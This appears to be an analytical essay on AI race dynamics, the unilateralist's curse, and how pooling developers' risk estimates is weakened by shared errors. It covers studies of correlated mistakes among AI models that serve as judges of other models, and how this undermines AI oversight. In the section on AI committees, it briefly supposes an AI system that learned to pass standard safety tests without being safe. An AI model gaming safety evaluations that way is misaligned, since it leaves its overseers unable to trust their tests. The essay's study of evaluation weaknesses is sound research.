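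Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 to build and would do damage of 100 to each player if it failed. Going first is better than coming second whenever the prize is above 12.5. With a prize of 20, the first player expects to lose 14 and the second expects to lose 20, so each would rather be first. The prize must exceed 37.5 for the winner to expect any gain, and 62.5 for the two players together to expect one. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because players race even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. If the damage rises from 100 to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5.

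The result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys. If holding back could prevent deployment altogether, the player who waited would lose nothing, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, partly because in its model a country's own restraint affects the risk. Two countries each choose to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and take full precautions. If they think losing control would be harmful enough compared with the benefit of winning, both prefer to pause. If they expect less harm, they may race, especially when they are nearly tied. In between, both may want to pause but only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind tries to overtake it.

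According to Tan, a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to go first, since it believes the alternative is a more dangerous system from someone else. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it equals the damage, D, multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of being safe. In the example, if the developer puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the premium is 5, and the prize needed to justify going first drops from 12.5 to 6.25. Because the premium grows with D, the developers most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. If the damage is 200 instead of 100, the developer will go first for no prize at all.

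This result is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan presents it as a formal version of the curse. The curse depends on mistaken estimates, so it disappears if everybody knows V. The saviour premium remains even if everybody's beliefs are correct. If the rival is in fact less careful and will deploy, going first may be the best remaining choice for both the developer and the public. In the curse, the other developers' restraint also gives a developer reason for doubt, whereas here the developer hurries because it expects its rival not to hold back.

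The curse can still arise when developers compare themselves with each other. Suppose two companies are equally careful, and each compares itself with its rival using independent and unbiased evidence. Each will wrongly judge itself safer half the time, so 75% of the time at least one will make this mistake and feel some pressure to go first. If companies tend to overrate their own safety, the figure will be higher. Sharing test results would reduce this kind of mistake, though it wouldn't end the race.

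Recent statements by company leaders fit competition better than the curse. In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry needed to slow its work, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Later that month he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, according to Compton and Lachter's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026). A developer that felt unable to stop alone might well ask for a general slowdown, while one that thought fast progress was safe would have no reason to. However, public warnings are easy to make, and Axios notes that some people took Hubinger's as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. Such warnings are better evidence of what companies want people to believe than of how companies decide about a particular model.

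### Several systems, each with its own risk

Even perfect judgment and no rivalry would leave a third problem. Suppose three developers each build a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. They have all measured the risk correctly and they all agree. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

The chance that at least one system fails grows with the number of systems released, just as the chance that at least one developer misjudges the risk grows with the number of developers in the unilateralist's curse. Better estimates don't reduce the risk of repeated releases. If three developers would each accept a risk of up to 10%, all three can stay within their limits while everyone else faces a combined risk above 10%. The later systems may also add less benefit if the first already does most of what people want.

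The figure assumes that the systems fail independently. If all three had the same hidden flaw, they would all fail or all work, and the total risk would still be 5%. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. The risk of theft adds up similarly. If thieves have a one-in-three chance of stealing each company's weights, and the attempts are independent, they will get at least one of the three sets about 70% of the time.

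### What pooling or a single project would change

All three problems can make the number of developers look like the cause of the danger, but changing who decides affects them differently.

| Problem | Does it remain if every estimate is right? | Effect of pooling estimates | Effect of a single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | No | Takes the decision away from the highest estimate, if outvoted developers hold back | Leaves one estimate, which may itself be wrong |
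| Competition | Yes | Little, unless the joint decision binds everyone | Ends the race inside the project's territory |
| Repeated risk | Yes | None, unless the group limits the total risk | Helps only if the project builds fewer or safer systems |

The two players in the suicide region could share every test result, agree that the system had a 20% chance of disaster, and still race. A binding vote could stop them, because neither would have to fear that the other would go ahead. Tan suggests changing the payoffs instead, either by requiring developers to post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification, or by sharing the winner's prize. In the numerical example, giving the second player 40% of the prize would be enough to make both wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. Neither remedy would correct an honest mistake about the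 danger.

A single national project would end competition between that country's companies. But the two players in Tan's model represent the United States and China, so if each country merged its developers into one project, the two projects would still be in the race the model describes. An international project that included both countries would end that race, provided nobody outside it could build a comparable system.

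Consolidation does not necessarily reduce repeated risk. A single project that releases three systems in a row, each with an independent 5% risk, creates the same 14.3% total risk as three companies that release one each. Consolidation would help if the project built one system instead of three, or if it learned enough from its first system to make the next one safer.

The original model also assumes that a release has the same value, V, whoever makes it, so when two developers disagree about that value, at least one is mistaken. But if one developer has much better safeguards, each may be right about its own release. A release by the careful developer might be worth +1 and a release by the careless one −1. Averaging accurate estimates of the two would give zero, which is wrong for both releases.

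Safeguards may well make that much difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 18 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic, but only five when they assumed practical precautions. Similarly, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026 and OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5 two weeks later could both have been right, because a model that refuses to write exploits has a different value from the same model without those refusals.

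Developers that pool their judgment would therefore have to specify whose system they are judging and what safeguards it has, and be willing to let one member go ahead while refusing another. A consolidated project avoids this difficulty because it has only one system to judge. But somebody has to choose which developers' staff and safety practices the project adopts, and that choice could determine whether V is positive or negative before anyone begins to estimate it.

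## When the developers' estimates are pooled

Suppose the five developers agree on exactly which system they are judging and what safeguards it has, and all act on a pooled estimate. Getting them to keep that agreement is a separate problem. The simplest way to combine their estimates is a majority vote. Mathematicians have studied majority votes for more than two centuries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

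In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote when one option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the two assumptions behind his result. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. The voters are also independent, so knowing that one is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. (The theorem compares groups of odd size, which avoids ties.)

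Voters of this kind behave like repeated tosses of a coin that lands on the correct side more than half the time. A short run of tosses may come out mostly wrong, but in a long run the share of correct tosses settles close to the coin's true rate, which is above one half.

Even a small increase in the number of voters helps, as adding two voters to a group of odd size shows. The new voters can change the result only if it was decided by a single vote. In that case, all the other votes cancel out and one voter decides the result. If each voter is right with probability c, the new pair corrects a wrong decision with probability (1 − c)c² and overturns a right one with probability c(1 − c)². The first probability is larger whenever c is above one half.

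When the true value of the system is −1, each developer is right 84.1% of the time. A majority vote among five developers is wrong when at least three make the same mistake. Exactly three do so 2.8% of the time (10 × 0.159³ × 0.841²), and four or five do so 0.3% of the time, for a total of 3.1%. A vote among three developers would be wrong 6.8% of the time, and a vote among eleven about 0.4%.

Under the any-one rule, these same five developers release the system 57.8% of the time. Their evidence, skill and motives are the same as under majority vote, but one overestimate is now enough to cause a release, instead of three. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as, in a sense, the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, because adding people brings the average estimate closer to the truth but pushes the highest estimate further above it.

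### Averaging the estimates

A vote records only whether each estimate is above or below zero. Averaging also uses how far above or below it is. When errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average error is

s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of one developer's error and N is the number of developers. With five developers and s = 1, this comes to 0.447. The average can then wrongly exceed zero only if its error is greater than +1, which is 2.24 of these smaller standard deviations. That happens 1.3% of the time. Because of the square root, each further improvement costs more, and halving the error again would take 20 developers.

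The table's last column gives the average value per decision when systems worth +1 and −1 are equally common. Someone who always knew the true value would average 0.50.

| Rule for five developers | Wrong go-ahead when V = −1 | Wrong refusal when V = +1 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One of them decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.47 |
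| Average of the estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| All must agree, and vote honestly | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.21 |

The last row reverses the first. If every developer has a veto, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group refuses too many good systems. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

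Bostrom and colleagues compare several of these strategies for a group of five and find that a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. The five do slightly better if they share all their information and act on their best joint estimate, which in this simple model amounts to averaging, but this requires the most communication. Pooling also does better than having each developer raise its own threshold. If four developers averaged their estimates, they would make each kind of mistake 2.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% and 6.3% when each used the higher threshold.

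They also consider letting the tallest person decide. This removes the unilateralist's curse, because the group no longer goes ahead more often than a lone member would. But it leaves most of the group's knowledge unused, so nothing corrects the tallest person's mistakes. This is why the second row of the table is so much worse than the third.

Full sharing has practical problems too. Telling one another how a dangerous system works may be dangerous, and the developers may still disagree after hearing all the evidence. In that case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the losers of a vote "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinion but not acting on it. If developers can't hold a vote, each can adopt a rule of going ahead only if it expects most of the others would approve. This helps as long as the more optimistic developers know they are more optimistic than the others.

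### When pooling makes things worse

If each voter is right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so a single voter does best.

A bias shared by all the developers can have this effect. If commercial pressure raises every estimate by 0.5 and V is −1, a lone developer wrongly goes ahead 30.9% of the time, a majority of five 17.5% and the average of five 13.2%. Pooling still helps, but the average is wrong about ten times as often as it would be without the bias.

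If the shared bias is 1.5, it exceeds the system's true harm, and pooling makes errors more likely. A lone developer is wrong 69.1% of the time, a majority vote 82.5% and the average estimate 86.8%. Averaging removes the random errors that would sometimes have led a developer to refuse, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Adding developers therefore helps only if their shared bias is smaller than the harm they are trying to detect, which they can't determine by comparing their answers.

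A group can have this problem with some systems and not others. Developers might judge most systems correctly but usually misjudge those with a hidden flaw that ordinary tests miss. For those systems, asking more developers that run the ordinary tests would only make the wrong answer look better supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that shared evidence makes voters' errors depend on one another, so independence is plausible only among decisions where that evidence is the same. But in some of those decisions the evidence is misleading, and most voters will be wrong. If voters are good judges more often than bad ones across all such circumstances, larger groups still do better overall, though they never become infallible.

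### When developers don't vote as they believe

Even developers that want the right decision may have reason to vote against their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that honest voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium in their model, even when all the voters want the same thing. If everyone else votes honestly, at least one voter could do better by not doing so. As with a raised threshold, a rational voter considers only the case in which its vote changes the result, and what it could infer from the others' votes in that case.

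The problem is clearest when all five developers must approve a release. Suppose that each has one test result, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 84.1% of the time. Suppose also that good and bad systems are equally common, and that releasing a bad system is as harmful as blocking a good one. A developer with an unfavourable result can affect the decision only if the other four have approved. If those four voted according to their results, there are four favourable results against its one, so it should conclude that its own test was wrong and approve too.

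But if every developer reasons this way, four approvals no longer mean that four developers got favourable results. In equilibrium, a developer with an unfavourable result approves about 54% of the time. The rule that looks strictest then lets through 8.5% of harmful systems, compared with 0.01% if everyone voted honestly and 3.1% under a majority vote. It also blocks 31.7% of good systems.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved in 1998 that if jurors vote strategically and must be unanimous to convict, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays above zero however large the jury is. Under other voting rules, that chance falls towards zero as the jury grows.

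A majority vote avoids the problem in this example. A developer's vote matters only when the other four are split two against two. Those votes cancel out, so the developer should follow its own evidence. More generally, McLennan showed in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* that whenever honest voting would make a group better than any of its members, some Nash equilibrium does so too, though the voters may have trouble finding it.

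Talking before a vote helps groups make better decisions. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with and without discussion. The rules led to quite different results without discussion, but discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. *Deliberative Voting*, a theoretical paper, similarly finds that when people can talk first, all voting rules except unanimity make the same set of outcomes possible.

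It is less clear that rival companies would talk honestly. According to *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, members of a group that needs unanimity can be expected to reveal everything only if they all know they want exactly the same thing. AI developers don't want the same thing, since each would profit from its own release. In the experiment in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, people with differing interests lied fairly little overall, but the more sophisticated participants lied consistently. Companies with lawyers and strategists are probably more like the sophisticated participants than the average one.

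The choice between voting and averaging affects how much a developer can gain by lying. In the earlier example, the five estimates averaged −0.8 and only one, at +0.3, was above zero. If that developer reported +4.4 instead, the average would rise just above zero and the group would release the system. One developer could force a release, much as it could under the any-one rule. In a vote, exaggerating would gain it nothing, because it would already be casting its one vote in favour. Voting is therefore safer when developers might not report honestly, although averaging is more accurate when they do.

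### Who gets a vote

Even an honest vote among developers may be biased towards release because of who becomes a developer. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some organisations may be unable to go ahead only because they thought the idea was bad and stopped working on it. A vote among the organisations that carried on would exclude them.

The effect could be large. Suppose that half of the variance in an organisation's error comes from its lasting outlook on the technology, and half from its tests of the particular system. If only organisations with a more optimistic outlook than average build the capacity, their estimates are too high by 0.56 on average. Averaging the estimates of five such developers then leads to a wrong go-ahead about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% for five organisations chosen at random.

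Adding five outsiders from across the whole range of outlooks lowers the figure to about 0.7% if they are as well informed as the developers. Outsiders would probably know less about the system. If their errors are twice as large, the figure is about 7%, still well below 12%. Outsiders can therefore improve the decision even if each is a worse judge than any developer, as long as they don't share the developers' bias.

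Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the pool should include everyone the decision will affect, for moral reasons, or anyone competent to judge it. Either group is harder to define than a list of companies, and someone has to choose which outsiders to include.

That choice can decide the result, because people who volunteer to assess AI risk aren't typical either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used much the same question as the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, but also to differences in the question and two years of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting group recruited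 mainly through a newsletter and social media, whose members tended to think an AI catastrophe fairly likely.

Choosing people for their expertise doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. A group of safety specialists would be better informed in the first case and biased in the second, and we can't tell from the survey which is true. A mixture of developers, safety specialists and people with no prior commitment seems safer than any one of these groups alone, because their biases may partly cancel out.

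### Medians, weights and stronger conclusions

Like a majority vote, the median, or middle estimate, is hardly affected by one extreme answer. In the 2023 survey, the median risk was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a group with a 10% limit would go ahead if it used the median and stop if it used the mean. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct chance of disaster, because it counts the minority who think the danger is very large. The median is better if those high answers are careless or strategic.

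Weighting votes by track record can also help. Suppose that five developers make independent errors, and that one is right 95% of the time and the other four 70% of the time. A simple majority is right only 90.3% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member. With independent errors, the ideal weight for each vote is log(c / (1 − c)), where c is that voter's chance of being right. This gives the best developer about three and a half times the weight of any other, so the others can outvote it only when all four agree, and the group is then right 95.4% of the time.

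It is hard to know who the best judge is, because nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. A group would have to rely on shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* tested this approach. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, and encouraged them to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

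Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have removed this shared error, and giving superforecasters more weight for their general record would have made the AI forecasts worse. The choice of weights also matters for risk estimates, since superforecasters often give much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do.

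Some methods push a pooled probability further from 50%. Suppose three people start out thinking a disaster is as likely as not, and then each sees a different piece of evidence that lowers their estimate to 20%. Someone who saw all three pieces should be more confident than any of them that the disaster won't happen. In odds, each person has moved from 1:1 to 1:4, so together the evidence justifies 1:64, or about 1.5%, and the average of 20% is too cautious.

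But this depends on the developers' starting estimates and on whether they had different evidence. If all three saw the same evidence, the right answer is still 20%. If they all started at 1% and separate evidence raised each to 20%, the right answer is about 99%. Almost any conclusion could therefore be right given the same three numbers. Most estimates of catastrophic risk are below 50%, so pushing them away from 50% would usually make a system look safer, even where the evidence had made the developers more worried. Developers that share only their final numbers can't tell which case they are in, which is a strong reason to share their reasoning too.

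### Structured methods and AI risk

Structured expert elicitation refers to methods for collecting judgments without letting the loudest or most senior person dominate. The best known is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that structured methods, including ones that weight experts by performance, are standard in high-stakes fields.

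*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to pool experts' estimates of AI risk. Each expert first studies the problem and writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, without hearing from anyone else. The organisers summarise the answers, using the median to limit the effect of outliers, and the group discusses where it disagrees. The experts then estimate again. They don't have to agree or even change their minds, which reduces the pressure to conform.

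Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried a process like this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated in two rounds how much AI would help a particular kind of attacker. They agreed more closely about probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their estimates also spread out more as the tasks the AI could do became harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable systems, where a release decision matters most.

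Murray and colleagues also asked language models to simulate the experts. The models gave similar probabilities but a lower total risk, and their estimates were less uncertain than the human experts', especially for more capable AI. A developer that replaced its expert panel with simulated experts would probably have got a lower risk estimate and been more confident in it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions yet, and see more immediate value in showing experts exactly where they disagree.

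*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a much larger group of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of one another's answers and anonymous explanations, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval mainly reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for an error they all share, and according to the study, people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

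Organisers can also misreport what people meant. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been rapid, then presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. Developers pooling estimates would need to check that they all answered the same question, since one might be judging the chance of any serious accident and another the chance of a global catastrophe.

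## How far developers make the same mistakes

Voting and averaging work as well as they do in the example because the five developers err independently. Suppose instead that all five use the same flawed test, which makes the system look safer than it is and raises every estimate by 1. The earlier estimates of −1.9, −0.2, −1.4, +0.3 and −0.8 become −0.9, +0.8, −0.4, +1.3 and +0.2. The average is now +0.2, and three of the five estimates are above zero, so the developers release the harmful system whether they average or vote.

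Averaging developers' risk judgments reduces only the errors that differ between developers, so a shared error harms any single decision as much as a bias would.

### The effective number of judges

The error correlation, ρ, determines how much pooling still helps. Suppose that N developers are equally accurate, that each one's error has a standard deviation of s, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation. If we add up all the errors, the variance of the total contains s² for each developer. It also contains ρs² for each developer paired with each of the others, which makes N(N − 1) further terms. Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which gives

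variance of the average error = s² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With independent errors the variance would be s²/N. The correlated group is therefore only as accurate as an independent group of size

effective number of judges = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, traces this correction to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The correction is exact when the errors follow bell curves and every pair is equally correlated. In that case, ρ is also the share of each judge's error variance that comes from a common source.

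At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five developers count as 1.67 independent ones. As the number of developers grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so even a thousand developers at this correlation would count as fewer than two independent ones.

The table gives the chance that five developers release the system when its true value is −1.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Effective number of judges | Any one may go ahead | Majority vote | Average of the estimates |
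|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 49.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 41.4% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A consolidated project that judges as well as one developer would release the system 15.9% of the time in every row. At ρ = 1, the five developers always have the same estimate, so it makes no difference which rule they use or whether a single project replaces them. When ρ is between 0 and 1, shared error weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of pooling. At ρ = 0.5, the curse adds about 25 percentage points to a lone developer's error rate, compared with 42 at ρ = 0, and averaging removes 6 points, compared with nearly 15.

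However, the two effects weaken at different rates. If the number of developers rises from five to twenty at ρ = 0.5, the error rate for averaging falls only from 9.8% to 8.4%, and adding more developers could never bring it below 7.9%. Under the any-one rule, the same increase raises the chance of a wrong go-ahead from 41% to 65%, because each added developer still has some error of its own and the outcome still depends on the largest error.

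Correlated errors also weaken a veto. If all five developers must approve a release and they vote honestly, they release the harmful system 0.01% of the time when their errors are independent, but 1.5% of the time when ρ = 0.5.

### Do separate teams err separately?

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this idea in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test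 cases to enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Their statistical test implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

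About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so having different teachers and classmates had not prevented them. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

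Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that ordinary testing may catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If AI developers' tests work the same way, careful testing would make each developer more accurate but also make the developers' remaining errors more alike.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would hold for other programs. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and they defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce shared faults.

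In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the same geometrical shortcut, even across different companies' models and different programming languages.

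Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Majority voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not faults that two of the three shared. More than half of the single programs never failed, so most of the improvement came from limiting the damage done by a few bad ones.

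### AI models with the same blind spots

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In a set of answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In the largest set, 349 models each answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Those models agreed on 42% of shared errors, against about 13% by chance.

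Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with others in its group from different developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups, and harder questions explained little of this.

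These measures of agreement aren't values of ρ, so they can't go straight into the formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number directly. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not have raised the figure above about 2.6.

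The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel, at 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel by several points. A group could benefit from relying on its best member only if it knew in advance which one that was.

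*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar results for AI systems that grade written answers. The median grade from several judges did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of material. One judge was confidently wrong on 83 items that all the others had also graded, and the median grade from three other judges was the same wrong grade on 82 of them.

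Forecasting is closer to what a developer does when it estimates a risk. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together they would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

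The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human range comes from earlier research on different questions, and part of the 0.77 correlation between the three models' errors reflects luck that no forecaster could have predicted. Two people who each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors however it lands, even if neither copied the other. But all three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, which is harder to explain by luck.

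### When developers use AI to assess AI

Developers use AI to test AI, so errors that models share matter for release decisions. Kohli describes AI judges as a standard way to score other models' output. If five companies each use a model to look for dangers in their test results, their separate risk estimates may all contain the models' shared mistakes.

An AI judge may also be a poor check on a system that resembles it. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched their own mistakes, and underrated stronger models by rejecting right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. In a test of dangerous knowledge, rejecting right answers would make a new model look less capable, and so safer, than it was.

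Choosing a judge from a different company only partly solves the problem. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, put a smaller Qwen model's accuracy at 71% and a Llama model's at 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

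A developer could also ask the same model many times. Bara tested this with short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. A small language model read each memo and estimated the company's revenue, and Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate, a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was far too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, each of which added new evidence, the range contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

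Agreement between reports doesn't show which of these situations a developer is in. Two reports that are each right 70% of the time might agree on a question whose two answers started out equally likely. Their shared answer is then 84.5% likely to be right if the reports are independent, but only 70% likely if one is a copy of the other. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can get both cases right, so someone also has to find out where each report came from.

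Shared error also affects how many approvals a group should require. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items in tasks such as fact-checking and code review. They estimated error correlations (ρ, as in the five-developer example) of about 0.6 between models from different families and close to 1 between repeated runs of a single model. In their voting model, even an unlimited number of judges who are each right 80% of the time would together err 21% to 90% as often as a single judge, over most of the range of correlations they measured.

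Li and Hai then looked for the number of required approvals that would give the lowest loss, given the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. A majority vote had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number according to relative harm reduced the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for shared error reduced it to 50.77 and changed the best number in 41% of cases. Accounting for relative harm therefore mattered more than accounting for shared error.

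They also found that unanimous approval can be a bad sign. If judges are more likely to make the same mistakes on bad items than on good ones, the items they all approve may include many bad ones whose flaws they all miss. One example would be an AI system that had learned to pass the standard safety tests without being safe.

### Surprises that experts share

People who forecast AI progress have made some of the same large errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts on AI gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four measures, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity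 cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

An event with a forecast probability of 24.6% will sometimes happen even if the forecast is sound. The four AI results also had much the same cause, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and nobody could calculate a reliable ρ from them. Pooling still improved accuracy across the tournament as a whole, where the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of individual performance.

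In later forecasts, groups with very different knowledge gave nearly the same answer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, new results put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

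Experts and superforecasters also agreed about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both groups' median forecast was about a 20% chance that AI would solve one by 2030 or substantially help to, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude solved one of the problems in November 2026.

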